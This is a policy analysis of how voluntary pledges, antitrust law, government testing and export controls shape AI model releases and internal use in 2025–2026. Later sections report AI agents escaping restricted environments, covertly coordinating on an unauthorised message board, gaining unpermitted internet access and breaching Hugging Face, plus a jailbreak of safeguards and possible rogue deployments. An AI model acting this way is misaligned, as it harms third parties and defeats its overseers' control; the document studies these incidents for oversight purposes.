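The dispute returned in August 2025, when sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, as Time (2025) reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

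Google's argument had some merit, because companies learn a good deal from early users and a model may change before its final version. But the public could already use this model, and it could cause real harm even if it was labelled experimental. The report would have been most useful during the three weeks when the model was available without one. A drafter can prevent this argument by tying the duty to publish a report to the first time anyone outside the company gets access, whatever label the company gives the model.

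### Exit through a missed deadline

xAI, another Seoul signatory, had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In February 2025 it produced an eight-page draft, which covered only unspecified future models, and promised a revised version within three months. The date in May passed without one. TechCrunch reported the lapse after a watchdog group, the Midas Project, noticed it. xAI published its final framework in August, and does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

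Nothing happened to xAI when it missed the three-month deadline. The company could say that it had published something by the Paris deadline and had set the later one itself. In the meantime, it kept developing and releasing models. A missed deadline can matter a great deal even if the company eventually delivers, because a framework published in August cannot govern a model released in July.

A deadline at least makes it visible when a developer fails to keep a promise. The developers that promised pre-release access at Bletchley could say for months that they were still working out the details, because critics had no deadline to hold them to.

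### How well companies kept the pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the 2023 pledge. It scores the sixteen companies' public disclosures against a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

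The researchers could give credit only for what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, the same as one that left them unprotected. The sixteen also include companies that do not train leading general-purpose models, so the average is less informative about the main developers than OpenAI's score might suggest. The researchers sensibly concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

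The simplest test of whether a company kept the Seoul pledge is whether it published a framework at all. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Twenty companies had joined the pledge by then. The SaferAI scores described earlier rate what those frameworks contain, not whether the companies follow them.

Neither kind of study measures whether companies keep the promise that matters most for deployment, which is not to release a model they judge too risky. A company that has never judged a model too risky cannot have broken this promise. Testing it would require finding a model that had crossed a threshold, establishing independently that its safeguards were inadequate, and checking what the company did. The companies hold most of the evidence needed for such a test.

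### When it pays to keep a promise to delay

A simple scenario helps explain why collective pledges are fragile and what could make them firmer. Suppose Larkfield has a rival, Ashdown, which has also finished a model that worries its testers. Each promises the other that it will delay its release by twelve weeks and improve its safeguards.

If the two companies enter the market at the same time, now or in twelve weeks, each earns 6 (the units are arbitrary and the numbers invented). A company that releases alone takes 3 from the other during the twelve weeks. Each release without the improved safeguards also reduces each company's result by 2, because of accidents and the political reaction. In each cell, Larkfield's result comes first.

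| | Ashdown delays | Ashdown releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield delays** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **Larkfield releases now** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Ashdown keeps its promise, Larkfield earns 6 by waiting and 7 by releasing. If Ashdown breaks its promise, Larkfield earns 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. Larkfield does better by releasing in either case, and so does Ashdown. Both therefore release and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had waited.

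This result depends on a company gaining more in customers from an early release (3) than it loses through harm from its own model (2). If Larkfield expected to lose 4 through that harm, it would wait whatever Ashdown did and would not need an agreement. A developer may therefore hold back a model because it fears an accident, so holding back is weak evidence that it would keep a promise that was against its interests.

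Breaking the promise is worth 1 more to Larkfield than keeping it, so a penalty above 1 makes keeping it the better choice if Larkfield is certain to be caught. If only one breach in four is discovered, the penalty has to be above 4. None of the pledges has an agreed penalty. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) and argues that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

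Observation can keep developers to a promise without a penalty, but only if it is fast. Suppose that Larkfield breaks its promise and takes customers worth 0.25 a week from Ashdown. When Ashdown finds out, it can stop these losses by releasing its own model, but it loses 2 by doing so. If its safeguards need more than eight more weeks, Ashdown would lose more by waiting, so it releases; if they need less, it does better to finish them.

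Larkfield can work this out in advance. If Ashdown will notice after two weeks, Larkfield gains 0.5 in customers by breaking its promise but then suffers the harm from both releases, and ends up with 2.5 instead of the 6 it would get by keeping the promise. If Ashdown will notice only after six weeks, Larkfield can expect to earn 7 by breaking it.

Everyone notices a general release immediately, so it is relatively easy to see whether a developer has kept a promise to delay one. A confidential release to forty banks might stay hidden for longer, and internal use for longer still. This difficulty of detection is the best argument for having evaluators inside both companies if rivals ever promise to slow their training or their internal use of AI. The threat to respond to a breach also has to be real, and Larkfield has little to fear if Ashdown's model is still months from completion.

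An exit clause can strengthen a promise between two companies that watch each other closely. If Larkfield knows that Ashdown may drop its own delay after a breach, Larkfield has less to gain from releasing first. The clause helps much less when a third company has promised nothing, because that company's release may free both Larkfield and Ashdown from their promises even though nobody has broken one.

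The model leaves out a lot, including developers' disagreements about how dangerous a release would be and the possibility that a company short of money may care more about the next twelve weeks than about its reputation. Karpf notes that Amodei's concerns had not led Anthropic to delay its planned stock market listing. Investors' expectations would raise the value of releasing early, so a larger penalty would be needed to prevent a breach.

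### Competition law

Rivals could make a delay firmer by signing a contract with dates, inspections and penalties. In the United States, such a contract could be illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds of agreement, including price fixing and agreements to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

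The antitrust risk of an agreement to delay depends largely on how a court classifies it. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as an output restriction, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. A promise to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own timetable, would look very different to a court. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act relaxes antitrust rules for some joint research, but it offers only partial protection.

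The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* is the main obstacle to defending an agreement between developers on safety grounds. The society had banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that cheap work could be dangerous. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is unsafe would be making a rather similar argument. They could try to distinguish their case by showing that the delay was a small part of a joint project, such as shared testing, that improved their products, and that it lasted no longer than the testing required.

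The three signed pledges largely avoid this problem, because each company promises to test and control its own models and no two companies agree on a release date. For the same reason, the pledges do little to hold back a release. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a footnote, he mentioned government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions.

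Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. But Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in mid-September that nobody had requested a meeting with his office, though he would grant one. The companies may have gone elsewhere first, or approached the division later.

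Officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", said Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that large developers could use the rules to keep out competitors. Smaller technology companies and some lawmakers share this worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that new companies could not bear the burdens that Anthropic can. The danger is real, because the companies best placed to set a common pace would also profit if nobody could overtake them.

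Guidance is more likely than an exemption. Woodward said the administration was considering an update to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said companies could share technical information about cyber threats. The statement would be a good model for developers that want to warn each other about a flaw or report an incident, but a poor one for a joint delay. When the agencies approved the exchange of threat data, they distinguished it from sensitive information about output or strategic plans, and a release date is close to both. No update appears to have come out by early December 2026.

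A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains whether the department intends to challenge a specific plan. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an exemption and welcomed guidance, and several recommended business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many there were, so this is a collection of informed opinions, not a survey.

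Even a favourable letter would only partly protect the companies. It guides the agency that wrote it, and courts may find it persuasive, but private parties and state governments could still sue. For example, a customer might sue after paying more because two developers had held back their models.

Developers can still make useful agreements. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Mondaq advises companies to define the project narrowly, limit the exchange of sensitive information and keep their decisions independent. Larkfield and Ashdown could probably agree on how to test for a dangerous ability, and each could publish its own rule for what it does when a model has it. An agreement that neither would release before October would be much harder to defend under antitrust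 law. A law could impose the same delay on both without an agreement between them, which is one reason Amodei has described regulation of all American frontier developers as the most effective way to slow them down.

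## Governments as testers, gatekeepers and customers

The US government can influence the release of an AI model without a law that sets the same timetable for every developer. Officials can test the model, press or order the developer to restrict it, or buy it and negotiate over its use. Most of these arrangements are formally voluntary, but in June 2026 officials caused Anthropic to withdraw one model and OpenAI to withhold another from most of its customers, two weeks apart.

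### Testing agreements

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. It made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

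The May agreements let the government evaluate a model before and after its public release, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Developers may also provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

Like those of private evaluators, these are rights to test and, in practice, to advise. But a warning from CAISI would have more influence if it reached officials with other powers.

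The UK's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before the model's launch in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The reports Kelly relayed, that Anthropic and OpenAI were withholding new models from the institute, came three months later. A larger budget evidently does not secure access. The institute receives about eight times the $10 million a year that its US counterpart, CAISI, gets, according to an Associated Press report in El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*.

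The same report describes some disorder at the American institute. The government has renamed it CAISSI to fit the president's preferred term, "superintelligence". One director lasted only days in April and the next a few months, and the institute has had no permanent head since. It has stopped publishing its findings, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office.

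Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both could happen, but if the institute doesn't publish its warnings, customers and legislators cannot act on them, and any response would depend on officials.

### The voluntary federal review

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a review for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose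 those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, when a developer can still change its plans fairly easily. Larkfield would have to submit Tern before the forty banks and hospitals got it. According to BGR Group (2026), a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14.

Participation is voluntary. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. This protection is limited, because section 5 preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer that felt coerced into the review could not rely on it in court.

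Officials had 60 days to design the review, so it did not yet exist when Anthropic and OpenAI launched their models in June. A White House official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that officials finalised the review in August. The White House does not plan to publish the details.

A columnist defended this secrecy in Semafor's *View*. He argued that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the review's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do, including offensive cyber capabilities it would want to keep private. That is a good reason to withhold test results but a weaker one to withhold the procedure, because without knowing the procedure, outsiders cannot tell whether the government expects a developer to wait if the testers object.

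### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). The order did not cover American users in the United States, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality might have been able to keep serving Americans.

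The licence requirement also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff so, unlike most safety agreements, it restricted some internal use as well as release.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

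The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

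The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The administration's and Anthropic's accounts conflict on the central question of whether the technique unlocked anything new. Anthropic's is more specific because it names the models it compared, but the company had an obvious interest in the answer. Kessler told the committee that the government had made its own assessment and that this work was CAISI's job. A published assessment would have helped to settle the question.

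Commerce eased the restrictions in stages. A second letter from Lutnick, on 26 June, allowed listed organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls until 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter, and customers regained access on 1 July.

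By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government's intervention therefore changed the product, though the finding that prompted the change came from another company.

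Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It would also work towards a common, voluntary industry standard. Anthropic presented some of this as a continuation of earlier work. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* said Lutnick's conditions looked like what Anthropic had to accept to get back online. If the promises were among those conditions, Anthropic agreed to more testing while its main product was unavailable.

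### Whether the order was lawful

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

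The main difficulty is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A customer in Toronto who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill that would let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that it does not already have this power.

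The Commerce Department could respond that access allows distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its replies to huge numbers of questions. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Programmers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as an export. The essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

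The second ground has a different weakness. The regulation is about military intelligence in particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world, whether a Canadian paralegal or a Russian intelligence officer.

Anthropic complied with the order but publicly disagreed with it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never need to decide whether they were lawful.

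### The clearance of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when they asked it to limit the release. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the request came from two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Sam Altman also discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic twelve days earlier. Another source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

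OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the government requested this, and that the preview was for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That could mean OpenAI only sent officials a list. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies involved, and that OpenAI had not expected it to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported the same requirement, citing OpenAI itself. Altman had told his staff much the same thing, so the press accounts are probably right.

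In its post, OpenAI cites no legal order and calls the limited preview a "short-term step" that should not become the long-term default. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. According to OpenAI's account in Quartz (2026), federal reviewers flagged concerns for the company to resolve, in a "collaborative back and forth". This is the closest public example of a US government test delaying a release, but it is unclear what the concerns were or whether they led OpenAI to change the model.

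Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that general release would follow on 9 July. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed this in a statement added to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "[n]o such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

The statement fits the text of the executive order but is hard to reconcile with the customer list. If OpenAI had been entirely free to decide, it could have added a twenty-first company without asking.

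The main steps that summer were as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who took it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Order for a voluntary review before release | President Trump | Executive order, with no new licensing power |
| 12 June | Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Lutnick, by letter | Export control statute and regulations |
| 12 June | Both models switched off for all users | Anthropic | Its own choice of how to comply |
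| By 25 June | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | None cited |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 allowed for listed users | Lutnick, by letter | Exemption from the licence requirement |
| 30 June | Remaining controls lifted | Commerce Department | End of the licence requirement |
| 7 July | General release of GPT-5.6 announced | OpenAI, after a reported green light | None needed, according to the White House |

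### The government as a customer

A government that buys a model may want fewer restrictions than the developer does. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The department then designated the company a "supply-chain risk" on national security grounds, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

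There is a reasonable argument for leaving such decisions to the state. Elected officials, legislators and courts decide what a country's armed forces may do, and they are accountable for those decisions. Otherwise, an unelected supplier could veto a lawful operation. Commanders also need to know that a system they rely on will keep working throughout a mission.

A developer can reply that any supplier may decline work it objects to, and that a use can be lawful without being safe. This reply is strongest when the objection is about reliability. If Larkfield's tests show that Tern misidentifies one vehicle in fifty, Larkfield may understand the risk of using Tern to select targets better than the department's lawyers do. The reply is weaker for surveillance, because the disagreement there is largely about what the law ought to allow, and a private contract is a poor way to settle that, though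 the developer doesn't have to help while the question is open.

A dissatisfied customer can usually buy from someone else. The designation went further by attaching a national security label to Anthropic over a disagreement about terms of use. It could also deter other parts of the government from dealing with the company, which Bove notes still relies heavily on federal contracts.

OpenAI has its own agreement with the department, which raises the same question of who decides when the two sides disagree about a use. The answer depends first on the contract's wording. A clause that permits "any lawful use" leaves most of the decision to the customer, whose lawyers will usually be the first to judge what is lawful, while one that incorporates the developer's usage policy leaves more of it to the developer. But a large customer can negotiate exceptions to a published policy, so it also matters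 which document prevails in a conflict and who at the developer may grant an exception.

Who operates the model can matter more than the wording of the agreement. If Larkfield runs Tern on its own servers and its staff maintain the filters, it can block a request to select targets. If the department runs Tern on a classified network with the filters removed, Larkfield may never learn of the request. Its right to refuse would then be of little use, as was OpenAI's objection to the Bing test in India, because Microsoft already had a working copy of GPT-4.

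### When a voluntary review can stop a release

The GPT-5.6 preview is the clearest case of a voluntary arrangement working as a right to stop deployment. Most customers could not access the model for thirteen days because the government had asked OpenAI to wait.

Kessler's testimony helps explain why the request worked. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. His answer is also the best available indication of what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. The government could have sent OpenAI the kind of letter it had sent Anthropic.

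The threat may not have been decisive, since OpenAI was working with officials before the Anthropic letter and had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with them. But Anthropic, the one company known to have resisted, fared badly. Officials had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. If those requests came before the letter, as seems likely, the voluntary arrangement ended when Anthropic refused.

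The British institute had no such threat behind it, and no way to insist when the two developers reportedly withheld their models.

The American stop right also has serious gaps. It rests on a reading of export law that a court could reject, and it formally covers only foreign users. In practice, these gaps may not help a developer much. A lawsuit can take months, and a developer could permanently lose customers after a few weeks without its best model, so it may give in before a court rules. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed those plans.

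The government has also published no standard for using this power. Larkfield could not know in advance which test result would lead to a letter, or what it would have to do to get the letter withdrawn. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Officials could also use this power for reasons unrelated to safety, and the Defense Department had already punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions that the department wanted removed.

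In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In November, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, Scripps News reported. Under such a law, a developer would know the test in advance and could challenge a refusal without first arguing over whether a chatbot's reply is an export.

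## Internal use, which most agreements do not reach

The White House's voluntary review gives officials access to a model for up to 30 days before its first limited release. Most safety agreements start at a similar point, because both sides can plan around a release date. By the time Larkfield submitted Tern for review, its engineers would have been writing code with the model for about three months, and its researchers would have been using it to design the next one. An outsider with a right to stop the release could not have stopped this internal use. If Larkfield only ever used Tern internally, the right would never apply.

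Apollo Research expects companies to keep more models for internal use. Its primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that a company using AI to automate its own research can get ahead of its competitors, and so may prefer to keep its best model private, possibly for the model's whole working life. The primer concentrates on the danger that a scheming model working on AI research could gather access and resources unnoticed, and the danger that a company could use rapidly improving AI to accumulate enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. A more ordinary danger occurred in 2026, when agents that a developer was running internally broke into another company's computers.

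Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see non-public information, including how staff used the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers the four weeks to 16 March. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without humans knowing.

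According to METR, each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one. METR said the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. This was a better result than METR got from its later project at Anthropic. But an assessment of one month cannot cover later models. In May and June, after METR's assessment period had ended, OpenAI began the training runs that led to the Hugging Face attack.

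### How to check what an agreement covers

The most important thing to find in an agreement is the event that triggers a review. "Launch" and "release" leave out internal use, and "deployment" may or may not include it. To cover internal use, a drafter could set the trigger as the day staff outside the training team first get access to Tern, or the day Tern first acts without a person approving each step.

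Some rules, such as those for the High and Critical levels in OpenAI's 2025 framework, depend on a capability threshold instead of a date. One weakness is that no one knows which level a model has reached until someone tests it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test of this kind, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would show what they could do.

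The agreement should also specify which versions of a model it covers. Larkfield might have a dozen saved checkpoints of Tern, a variant with different final training, and a smaller model trained on Tern's answers. An agreement that named only "Tern" could lead to disputes about whether it covered each of these. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident shows how hard it can be to keep track of versions. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but six days later they found and shut down another checkpoint.

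Agents in training or testing are the easiest to overlook, because "internal use" suggests an engineer with a coding assistant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that before the attack, the company monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of many important training runs, but did not monitor the tests from which the agents escaped. Apollo defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. A test arguably fits this definition, but a training run fits less easily because nobody has yet made the model available for anything.

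OpenAI's newer monitoring rule avoids the problem by referring to what the model can do during a run. It applies to all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, it also covers any other use with tools. An agreement could use this wording.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused and restored

In the spring of 2026, a limited number of OpenAI's staff were using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had publicised the model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reported that the model also did things that no pre-deployment test had predicted. On one task, it was told to post its results only on the company's Slack. Instead, it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and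 posted them on a public website, where other researchers used them before OpenAI withdrew the post.

OpenAI noticed such problems because it was monitoring the model's use. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. The post attributes all of these decisions to "we" and doesn't date the pause. Access had resumed "several weeks" before the public heard about this, so outsiders who relied on the announcement could not have objected to the restart.

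The process was still sensible. OpenAI gave few people access, withdrew it when the model misbehaved, and tested the changes by replaying situations in which the model had gone wrong. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since the restart. However, the people who judged the remaining failures minor worked for OpenAI, which wanted to use the model.

The same question arises on a smaller scale with the new monitor, which can pause a session and alert the employee who started it. That employee can then decide to continue. This works well for false alarms, but when the alarm is real, the person deciding wants the task finished and may not recognise the danger.

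### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. The details come from OpenAI's own technical report, which is unusually frank.

In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking a test called ExploitGym that were also using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

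A shared server failed on 4 July under the load from the agents' activity. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. They blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's supplier, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI says that cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, but not who approved the restart. The leaders responsible for handling the incident did not know about the message board, even though two groups of their colleagues had seen it.

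The agents regained internet access within about a day, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the following day, but as a customer concerned about its own data.

After an alert on 19 July about OpenAI's own systems, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the passwords had already been revoked. It informed Hugging Face the same day, 20 July, and OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July.

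OpenAI then stopped the tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the main model responsible and of models derived from it. The earlier failures had more to do with who had the information than with a lack of power to stop the tests. The on-call staff could apparently have recommended stopping the June test, but they saw no reason to. The leaders who dealt with the July failure might have kept the tests closed for longer if they had known what the team in May knew.

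It also seems that nobody had settled who should decide. OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving restarts. It is also building a system that would end a test automatically if on-call staff did not respond to an alert. This would be a significant improvement, because a missed alert would no longer let the test continue.

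OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but not the sighting in May, the decision of 27 June or the response to the server failure. The public depends on OpenAI's account of these three events, which matter most for understanding how the company governs internal use.

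On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute discovered a similar problem in its tests. Models had gone beyond the simulated networks they had permission to attack. Because the institute was running the tests, it stopped them without having to persuade anyone, and it contained the activity within about an hour. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The institute did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. OpenAI (2026) published an account the next day, which also disclosed that a private tester, Irregular, had reported a model attacking a real website that it had mistaken for part of an exercise.

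### The pauses in training and internal work

The attack led to much broader pauses. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed work one workload at a time. On 18 August, it also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. When OpenAI reported the restart on 1 September, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

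OpenAI said the two-week pause covered models "intended for deployment". The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had dealt with that model separately, but if another organisation used the same phrase in a safety agreement, the agreement would not cover future prototypes of this kind.

OpenAI disclosed its August restrictions on Astra much faster. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared within a day of the conclusion that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and announced a pause in internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. A developer can evidently disclose a decision on internal use before the matter is closed. In late September, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that OpenAI had also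 paused training of some capable models while it strengthened its safeguards.

Anthropic's November measures were more preventive. The 14-day wait before Anthropic may use a newly trained model for AI research applies directly to internal use, and the delay in training its next model came even earlier in development. METR's embedded researchers could raise concerns during either period, but Anthropic would decide what to do about them.

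The table sets out who made each decision, as far as the companies have disclosed it.

| Activity | Who noticed the problem | Who stopped it | Who allowed it to resume | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI, through monitoring | OpenAI; no person or body named | OpenAI; no person or body named | 20 July, weeks after access resumed |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, early July | Responders, after a server failed | Incident responders | Not identified | JFrog on 6 July, about the software flaw; the public in August |
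| The same tests and the model responsible, late July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI's responders, reporting to executives | Tests subject to review; OpenAI put the model's weights in restricted storage | Hugging Face on 20 July; the public on 21 July |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI, after the attack | OpenAI; no person or body named | OpenAI, once it judged its new requirements met | 18 August; 1 September for the largest run's restart |
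| Internal work on Astra below the new security standard | OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI; no person or body named | OpenAI, one workload at a time | 7 August, within a day of the finding |
| Training of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, after at least six weeks | November, when it announced the delay |

The developer made every decision to stop or resume. Hugging Face was the only outside organisation to notice a problem before the developer did, and it was the victim of that problem.

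### Whether internal use deserves a lower bar

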